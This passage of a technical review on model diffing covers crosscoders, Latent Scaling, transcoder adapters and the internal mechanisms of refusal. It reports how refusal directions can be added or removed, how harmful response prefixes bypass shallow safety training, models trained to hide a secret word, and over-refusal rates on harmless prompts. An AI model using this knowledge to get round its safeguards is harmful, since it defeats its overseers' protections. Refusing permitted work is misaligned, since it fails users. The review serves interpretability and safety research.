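Each dictionary entry $j$ is called a latent. The encoder vector $e_j$ and the offset $b_j$ determine how active it is, with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The decoder vector $d_j$ is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. A standard training loss is

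$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \lVert d_j \rVert.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with every active latent, so the SAE learns to use few of them.

Two SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints would have different latents, and someone would have to match them. A crosscoder avoids this by training one dictionary on both checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and computes one activation $f_j$ per latent from both states. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one per model:

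$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

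Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if $\Delta$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Suppose the chat vector has length 2. A base vector of length 1.9 gives a $\Delta$ of 0.525, so the latent is shared. A base vector of length 0.1 gives 0.975, so the latent is chat-only. A base vector of length 1 gives 0.75, so the latent gets none of the three labels. The 0.9 threshold means that a chat-only latent's base vector is at most one-fifth as long as its chat vector.

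A crosscoder was trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with an L1 penalty on both decoder vectors. Of its 73,728 latents, 53,569 were shared, 1,437 were base-only and 3,176 were chat-only.

### How a shared feature can look new

Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in the base model and the penalty pushes its base vector all the way to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and let each unit of decoder length cost 1. For a feature of strength $s$ and a decoder vector of length $c$, the loss is

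$$(s - c)^2 + c,$$

which is lowest at $c = s - 0.5$, or at zero if that is negative. The chat vector gets a length of 1.0 and the base vector a length of 0, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. The true strengths would give 0.87, outside the chat-only band. The feature is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with a different latent. Take three texts and a feature of strength 1. Both models represent it on text A, only the chat model on text B and only the base model on text C. A crosscoder can describe this in two ways without any reconstruction error:

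| Dictionary | Text A | Text B | Text C | L1 penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only and one base-only latent | shared | chat-only | base-only | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | both | chat-only | base-only | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

The upper dictionary is easier to interpret because its chat-only latent is active only where the models differ. But both dictionaries have the same L1 penalty, because one latent with two vectors of length 1 adds as much to the penalty as two latents with one such vector each. The crosscoder may therefore learn the lower dictionary, in which the "chat-only" latent is also active on a text where the base model has the same feature.

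In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, each pairing a chat-only latent with a base-only one that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts, so the base and chat models seem to encode some features in the same way but use them in different contexts.

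### Checking latents against the base model

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

Doing the same for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both.

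They then compute the ratio separately for two parts of the activations, the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. After complete shrinkage, the feature shows up in the base model's reconstruction error. They leave the latent itself out of the reconstruction, so in the shrinkage example the error contains 0.4 of the feature in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model. The error ratio is 0.27, and the latent fails because this is above the limit of 0.2. After decoupling, the feature shows up in the base model's reconstruction. The chat-only latent in the lower dictionary is active on texts A and B, but the base reconstruction contains the feature only on A. The reconstruction ratio is 0.5, and this latent also fails because the ratio must be below 0.5.

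Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs (100 per input on average) and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push useful base vectors to zero. The limit on active latents also favors the upper dictionary in the example, which needs three activations instead of four.

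The table compares the two crosscoders on five pairs of models. "False" means that Latent Scaling gave a ratio above 0.6, so the feature was clearly present in the earlier model too.

| Earlier model → later model | L1: later-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: later-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
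| Llama 3.2 1B → chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → Meditron3 (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → Nemotron (reinforcement learning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, the earlier model had already gone through post-training, and BatchTopK found no latents specific to the later one. The extra training may still have added features, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a model-specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one. To remove this bias, they tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that existing crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning,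 which changes only a small part of a model's behaviour, and proposes a loss that prioritises directions that differ between the models.

The number of chat-specific latents also depends on the cut-off. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has 134 chat-only latents by decoder norm, but 301 latents have a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.2 and 979 have a ratio below 0.4.

### What remained specific to Gemma's chat version

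Most of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences or feelings. Others respond to jokes, missing information, the requested length of the answer, or requests for a summary. Several concern refusal and have different triggers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or stereotypes about a group.

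Steering shows that at least some of these latents affect the output. When Minder and colleagues added the latent for dangerous instructions to the question "How do I make cheese?", the model responded that it could not explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned safety. When they added the stereotype latent at five times the strength, its response included a warning against generalizing about people. Both responses then discussed making cheese.

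In a broader test, the researchers measured how much of the difference between the models the latents explain. They took the base model's state at layer 13, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared this hybrid's predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. From the BatchTopK crosscoder they took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Adding the half with the higher $\Delta$ values reduced the divergence by 50 per cent over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a higher $\Delta$ were no more effective, as expected if many of its chat-only latents were errors.

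Adding all the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 78 per cent on those early tokens, but by only 59 per cent over full responses. Over full responses, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the part it did reconstruct. A list of chat-only latents therefore omits some of what post-training changed, especially for longer answers.

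About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat-template tokens. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's states at those tokens and the base model's states everywhere else, it came at least as close to the chat model as it did with the more chat-specific half of the latents. Loos and Eberle's cache exchanges also suggested that template tokens are important.

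However, the unfamiliar template could make a latent look chat-only, just as it made some base models look immune to cues in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The base model might have an equivalent feature that activates at the last word of a plain-text request for a summary. The crosscoder would miss the match because it compares the two models at the same token of the same text. Running the base model on plain-text versions of the prompts that activate a chat-only latent would test this.

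### What "new" can mean

A chat-only latent can be new in three senses, and each requires different evidence.

A feature is new if the base model doesn't represent the corresponding property on any suitable input. Finding no match for one latent on one set of texts is weak evidence that a feature is new. A researcher could also train probes for the property on the base model's activations, using several layers and prompt formats. If those probes fail where probes trained the same way on the chat model succeed, the evidence is much stronger.

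A feature is newly used if the base model already had it but post-training changed when it is active or what later layers do with it. The latent for false statements could be an example. Laubrock could decode whether a statement was true from all six base models he tested, so Gemma's chat version may have learned to apply existing information to what a user says. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a novel latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

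A latent may also appear new because of the dictionary rather than a change in the model. Shrinkage and decoupling cause this, and the dictionary's size, training data and random starting values can too. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds can divide them up differently. One might have a single latent for false statements by the user, while the other has separate latents for wrong dates and wrong places. If the two models differ only in how they handle places, the first dictionary's latent might count as shared and the second's latent for wrong places as chat-only, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same pair of models.

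The share of chat-only latents can vary between crosscoders trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models. In one trained by other researchers, 265 of 16,384 latents (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. This comparison doesn't test seeds alone, because the second crosscoder was also smaller and its training data did not use Gemma's chat template, which Minder and colleagues suggest may explain the lower number. The second crosscoder showed the same signs of shrinkage and decoupling, so the two errors are not limited to one dictionary.

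To measure the effect of the seed, a researcher would train several dictionaries that differ only in seed, match their latents by decoder direction and by the texts that activate them, and keep only those that recur. The table above uses one dictionary of each type per pair of models, so it doesn't show how much the counts would vary between seeds. The rerun band measures a separate source of variation, the spread between training runs of the language model itself. A latent that recurs in every dictionary might still be missing from a model trained again with the same recipe.

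### Other ways to find changed features

Researchers can also compare checkpoints without a crosscoder. The methods differ in what the dictionary learns to reconstruct.

| Method | What the dictionary learns to reconstruct | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model SAE applied to the tuned model | the base model's activations | which existing features are active more or less often | features new to the model have no latent |
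| Difference SAE | tuned activations minus base activations on the same text | which directions changed | a stronger feature looks like a new one |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning of the dictionary | first the base model's activations, then the tuned model's | which latents move | latents can also move because of the extra training |
| Transcoder adapter | the change in each MLP's computation | which inputs trigger new computation | changes in attention are left out |

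A base-model SAE helps researchers find newly used features, because each latent keeps its meaning while they compare its activity in the two models. Anything the dictionary lacks ends up in the reconstruction error, so a rise in that error on certain prompts may reflect a new feature. The error may also rise simply because the SAE was never trained on chat-template tokens.

A difference SAE uses none of its latents to represent what stayed the same. Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that it captures more of the behavioural difference than a crosscoder does. But subtracting the base model's activations discards each feature's starting level. A feature that grew from 2.0 to 2.5 and one that grew from 0 to 0.5 both show a difference of 0.5, so researchers have to check the base model's activations to tell them apart.

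In stage-wise diffing, researchers take an SAE trained on the base model, continue training it on the tuned model and record how its latents change. Each latent starts from a known direction, so researchers have less need to match separate dictionaries afterwards. A suitable control is a copy of the SAE trained further on the base model for equally long, since its latents would also change somewhat.

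### Transcoder adapters for a reasoning model

Transcoder adapters describe changes in computation, whereas the other three methods describe changes in activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. In each layer they trained a transcoder $T$ to make up the difference between the old MLP and the new one:

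$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Everything else, including the attention weights, came from the tuned model. Training rewarded the combined model for matching the tuned model's predictions and internal states, and penalized active features. Training also included a bridging loss, which feeds the states of one model into the remaining layers of the other and measures whether the predictions still agree. This keeps later adapters from merely correcting the mistakes of earlier ones.

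The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything. On text written by the tuned model, the base model's top prediction differed from the tuned model's for 39.2 per cent of tokens. Combining the tuned model's attention with the base model's MLPs reduced this to 28.5 per cent, and adding the adapters reduced it further to between 9.2 and 13.6 per cent, depending on how many features were active. The adapters also reproduced the long written-out reasoning and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gain on mathematics and science benchmarks.

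The version with the tuned attention and the base model's MLPs showed little sign of reasoning, so the MLP changes are necessary for it. They may not be sufficient, because the adapters always ran alongside the tuned attention. Combining the tuned MLPs with the base model's attention would test whether the MLP changes are enough.

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the adapter features by the texts that activate them. About 48 per cent looked like general language features, and 37 per cent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6 per cent were directly related to reasoning behaviour, for example by promoting the word "Wait". The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by increasing domain knowledge than by teaching reasoning-specific structures, but they call the classification a rough measure.

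The share of features is a poor measure of their importance. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the model's hesitation words to 2.4 per cent of the adapter features. Removing these features shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The example texts were also reasoning transcripts full of technical content, so many features of the base model might receive the label "technical" on the same texts. Classifying the base model's neurons in the same way would provide a comparison.

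An adapter feature represents a new computation by construction, but the base model may already have represented the property that triggers it. Hu and colleagues point out that the texts that activate a feature don't show whether it did. For example, the base model might already detect doubtful steps in a proof, in which case an adapter feature that responds by promoting "Wait" would be a new use of existing information.

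### What the SimPO percentages count

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to explain why one post-trained model scores higher than another. It compares Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model, with a version trained further with SimPO, a preference-training method similar to DPO but without a reference model. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the SimPO version scored 20 points higher than the original overall, or 15 points higher after a correction for style.

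Researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on an instruction-tuned model and a SimPO model, and found no latents specific to either. They then compared each model with the pretrained base model, using a separate crosscoder for each pair, and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. A language model sorted these latents into categories. The study reports that SimPO increased safety features by 32.8 per cent and instruction-following features by 151.7 per cent, while features for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5 per cent.

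These percentages are changes in each category's share of the specific latents. They don't measure how active the latents are or how strongly they affect the output. The counts in this table assume totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the reported 113 and 92, because the published shares match whole numbers of latents with those totals.

| Class of latents | Share before SimPO | Share after SimPO | Reported change | Implied number of latents |
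|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | +6.0% | 19 → 16 |
| Specialized capabilities, such as code and mathematics | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 → 21 |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 → 4 |

The number of safety features rose by one, from 18 of 112 latents to 19 of 89, so most of the increase in their share comes from the smaller total. The difference in share is about one standard error, even if each latent counts as an independent observation. With these totals, a change from one latent to two would produce the 151.7 per cent increase, and a change from four to one fits the 68.5 per cent decrease.

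Changes this small could easily come from the dictionaries. The two sets of latents belong to separately trained crosscoders, so retraining either one could add or remove a few latents in a category. The direct comparison avoids this problem because both models share one dictionary, and it revealed nothing specific to SimPO. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model uses existing representations, which fits that result better than the category percentages do. They acknowledge that their analysis can't show that the differences between latents cause the differences in performance.

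### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In these comparisons, nobody knows in advance which features post-training added, so it is hard to tell which method is right. Researchers therefore often test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have one unusual property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a set of false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, and six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had been trained only on sequences of numbers and had come to prefer cats.

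The method doesn't require a dictionary. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each tuned model and its original version, and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words and also used them to steer the tuned model. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model with a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

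An AI agent based on GPT-5 used this information to guess what each model had been trained for. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models, and specific details more than 30 times better.

The researchers suspect that the models overfit to what the training examples have in common. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting all of its activations towards cakes, whatever the prompt, because there are no examples about other subjects to penalize the shift. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

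A diffing method can therefore succeed on such a model by detecting a constant shift. Ordinary post-training uses hundreds of thousands of examples on many subjects, so promoting a single topic on every input would not help. Most of what the model learns must depend on the prompt, as when it refuses one request and answers another. A method that detects the cake model's training might miss a conditional change like this. The evaluation of *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the same four kinds of test model, so its results may not carry over to chat-tuning. The same caution applies to the narrow behaviours that Loos and Eberle trained into their models, because a constant shift could be part of what they moved with the cache.

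Ordinary post-training also keeps some things the same across examples, notably the chat template and the assistant role, and many of Gemma's chat-only latents are active on template tokens. A fairer test would use a model trained on a broad post-training mixture in which a small share of the examples teach the unusual property, and all examples use the same template.

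## How the training method changes refusal

Several of the chat-only latents in Gemma concern refusal. To refuse well, a model has to detect that a request is harmful and then decline it, and post-training can change either step. The refusal rate alone can't show whether a model that refuses too often is misclassifying harmless requests as harmful or classifying them correctly and declining anyway.

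### Recognizing harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two steps at different token positions in three chat models. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request with that at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer. At each position, they computed one average state for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. For each request the model handled wrongly, they then checked which average its state resembled more.

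When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request mostly resembled its state for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, it resembled the state for other requests the model had answered. When the model refused a harmless request, its state resembled that for other harmless requests at the first position and for other refused requests at the second. The state therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one, although in Llama 2 the decision became visible only in the later layers.

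Steering experiments support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to separate them. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to a confirmation such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction may just promote words like "No", but even then it doesn't work by changing the model's judgment of the request.

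Representing harm and refusal separately is useful to a model. Harm matters in tasks other than refusing, such as summarizing a crime report. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they lack an ability or the request leaves out necessary information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals unrelated to safety.

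### The refusal direction

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction in layer $l$ as a difference of means:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} h^{(l)}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of harmful prompts, $\mathcal{S}$ a set of harmless ones and $h^{(l)}(x)$ the residual stream at a chosen token position. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this vector makes chat models refuse harmless instructions. In the eight models that *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested, adding the model's own refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2.

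The formula doesn't separate harm from refusal. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, the difference between the two averages reflects both harm and refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused, which ties the direction more closely to the model's behaviour.

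This matters when comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Suppose the base model represents harm but has no tendency to refuse, so its direction is (1, 0), with harm on the first axis and refusal on the second. If training adds an equally strong refusal signal, the direction becomes (1, 1). The cosine similarity is then only 0.71, even though the model recognizes harm exactly as before. A change in direction like the one Du and colleagues found between base and post-trained models can therefore come from the added refusal signal alone.

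### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with each of three methods: ordinary SFT on safe responses, ORPO, and what they call reasoning-augmented SFT, which puts a chain of reasoning about whether the request is harmful before the response.

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, uses pairs of responses as DPO does, but needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred responses in a set of pairs, the rejected responses became more likely too. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

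$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

$P$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so that long responses don't automatically score near zero. If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty is 0.51 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. If training lowers $P$ for the rejected response to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4 and the penalty falls to 0.22. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

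They measured how often each model complied with 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, and how often it refused 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which look dangerous. Each cell gives the two rates in per cent, with harmful compliance first, and lower is better for both.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
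| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO reduced harmful compliance most in every model, and SFT caused the most refusals of harmless prompts. These results contradict a summary in the appendix, according to which reasoning SFT reduced successful attacks most. On StrongREJECT, a smaller set of 420 harmful prompts, compliance was much lower with reasoning SFT than with SFT in Llama (6.7 per cent against 34.3) and Gemma (7.9 against 31.0), but it was lower still with ORPO.

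### Directions and layers

In all three models, each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's, and the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning SFT.

The directions agree in different layers in different models. In Gemma, all three methods partly converge in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO then falls slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only SFT and ORPO converge in the middle layers. Llama shows the least convergence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because Google trained it to imitate a larger model, but they didn't test this.

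They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in each layer, dividing the length of the refusal direction by the average length of the states. In Llama and Qwen, they report that this ratio peaks around layers 22 to 30 after SFT and ORPO, but rises gradually after reasoning SFT. In Gemma, the ratio after ORPO is highest in late layers. In the appendix, they also report that the ratio for Gemma's reasoning model is high in two separate groups of layers, 24 to 26 and 36 to 37, so the gradual rise isn't a general effect of reasoning chains.

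The researchers patched states from harmless prompts into runs on harmful prompts to find the layers that affect refusal. The effect was largest in late layers in every trained model. This is weak evidence about the training, because late states already include the results of most earlier computation.

Nguyen and colleagues call the layers with the largest separation "recognition layers" and those with the largest patching effect "execution layers". Steering towards refusal worked better in the recognition layers, where it cut harmful compliance in Gemma's reasoning model from 36.0 to 17.2 per cent. In the execution layers, it cut compliance from 38.0 to 32.8 per cent. The Gemma models' general capability, measured with multiple-choice knowledge questions, stayed about the same.

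This comparison is not enough to justify the layers' names. States grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector of a given length disturbs earlier layers proportionally more, and the recognition layers are mostly early. The paper also defines the steering vector so that it is longest where the separation is largest. Scaling the vector to the same fraction of the state's length in each layer would show whether the recognition layers are more responsive.

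### Heads and MLPs

The component results vary more. In this table, a positive effect means the component promotes refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | all components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | all components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
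| Qwen3 8B | late MLPs promote refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Nguyen and colleagues find that refusal in Llama depends less on attention heads and more on MLPs after reasoning SFT or ORPO than after SFT. Head 25 works against refusal in all three versions, but its effect shrinks from −0.33 with SFT to −0.20 with reasoning SFT and −0.15 with ORPO. Qwen relies mainly on MLPs whatever the training method. In Gemma, heads and MLPs contribute almost equally after SFT and ORPO, but heads have hardly any effect after reasoning SFT.

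The researchers argue that reasoning SFT installs a distinct type of circuit that is largely independent of architecture. Although an MLP has the largest effect in all three reasoning models, it promotes refusal in Llama and works against it in Gemma and Qwen. A top-ranked MLP is also not unique to reasoning SFT. According to the appendix, an MLP ranks first in eight of the nine trained models, all except Llama after SFT.

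The method also favours MLPs. Only heads had to rank highly in attribution patching to reach the exact test. The researchers note that attribution patching often gave estimates with the wrong sign, so the search could have missed an important head. An MLP is also a much larger unit than a head, since each layer has one MLP but 16 or 32 heads. The search covered only the five most influential layers, which were mostly late, so it couldn't find components that detect harm earlier in the network.

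When the prompts were resampled, the component rankings were stable for Gemma's reasoning model, with an average correlation of 0.93 with the original ranking, but much less stable after SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). Low correlations are expected when many components have nearly equal effects, so they are consistent with the description of those two circuits as evenly spread, but they make it unwise to name a most important component in either.

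### Whether the objective explains the difference

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that "training method, not just data, reshapes how refusal is computed internally". They describe the data as matched, so that only the training objective varies, but the details don't support that description.

SFT and reasoning SFT use the same loss and the same number of examples, 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related, but differ in the text that the model learns to produce. The distinct direction after reasoning SFT, which is the finding that replicates best, therefore results from the difference in training text.

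ORPO differs from SFT in both its loss and its training data. It used 11,179 response pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. This is fewer examples than SFT used, but almost three times as many about safety. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, that comes to about 260 updates, compared with 470 for SFT. ORPO's strong refusals could come from the penalty on rejected responses, the additional safety data, or the lack of harmless examples to balance it. The similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions is unsurprising, since ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss.

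Training two models on the same pairs, one with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and one with $\lambda$ at zero, would separate these explanations. With $\lambda$ at zero, ORPO becomes SFT on the preferred responses, so comparing the two models would isolate the effect of the penalty.

The refusal direction after reasoning SFT may also be distinct partly because the decision to refuse comes later. Gemma's and Qwen's reasoning models open their answers with a block of reasoning, even for harmless requests. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, when such a model is about to start reasoning and may not yet have settled on refusing. This explanation is less convincing for Llama, because the examples in the appendix show its reasoning model refusing direct harmful requests without such a block, and its direction was still distinct. Measuring the direction again at the end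 of the reasoning would help to test the explanation for Gemma and Qwen.

Another uncertainty is whether Qwen3 8B had already been post-trained. Nguyen and colleagues say they started from base models, but they also call Qwen3 8B a reasoning model whose thinking mode they had to switch on or off. Before their training, it already refused 17.2 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent for Gemma. If Qwen had already been post-trained, their training altered an existing refusal mechanism in it but may have had to create one in the other two models.

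All the directions and component effects come from the same 256 pairs of prompts. When the researchers resampled these pairs, the new directions mostly had a similarity above 0.9 to the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. The choice of prompts from this set therefore can't fully explain the similarity of only 0.72 to 0.8 between the SFT and ORPO directions in Gemma's late layers. But resampling doesn't show whether a different set, such as one with borderline requests or refusals for other reasons, would give the same results.

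Each combination of model and method also appears to have been trained only once, so differences between seeds could account for some of the variation. Even between two tests of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

Training on written-out reasoning about safety gave a different refusal direction from training on responses alone in all three models. But the claim that preference training produces a different mechanism from imitation remains untested, because the loss and the data both changed at the same time.

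### Two senses of shallow alignment

Nguyen and colleagues present their work as going beyond "shallow alignment", a term from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Safety training is shallow, in that paper's sense, if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. A model can then seem safe because it reliably begins with "I cannot", even though, if the response begins differently, the rest of the harmful answer is about as likely as it was before safety training.

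Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B by calculating the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. They also found that the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the test prompts, but to only 2.1 per cent when they started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot".

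Qi and colleagues trace models' failure to recover from a harmful opening to the training data. Human-written examples don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on artificial examples of such recoveries, the share of harmful continuations after five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent.

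The order of training examples can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that a staged curriculum suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO does between positions 20 and 100 of a response.

Shallow alignment, in its mechanistic sense, means that refusal depends on only a few parts of the network. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another in which 5 per cent of the neurons account for over 90 per cent of the causal effect. Such a mechanism is fragile because changing a few components can disrupt it.

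Neither kind of shallowness implies the other. A single head could promote refusal at every token of a response, which would make the alignment deep in Qi and colleagues' sense but concentrated in one component. A hundred components could also each raise the probability of "I cannot" at the first token and have no effect after that. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, also lists insufficient alignment depth and weak internal defences as separate limitations.

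Concentration isn't a reliable sign of unsafe behaviour in the three-method comparison either. The largest single effect, +0.90, is in Llama's reasoning model, which complied with far fewer StrongREJECT prompts than the SFT model did. In the SFT model, the dominant head reduces refusal, so removing it should make the model refuse more.

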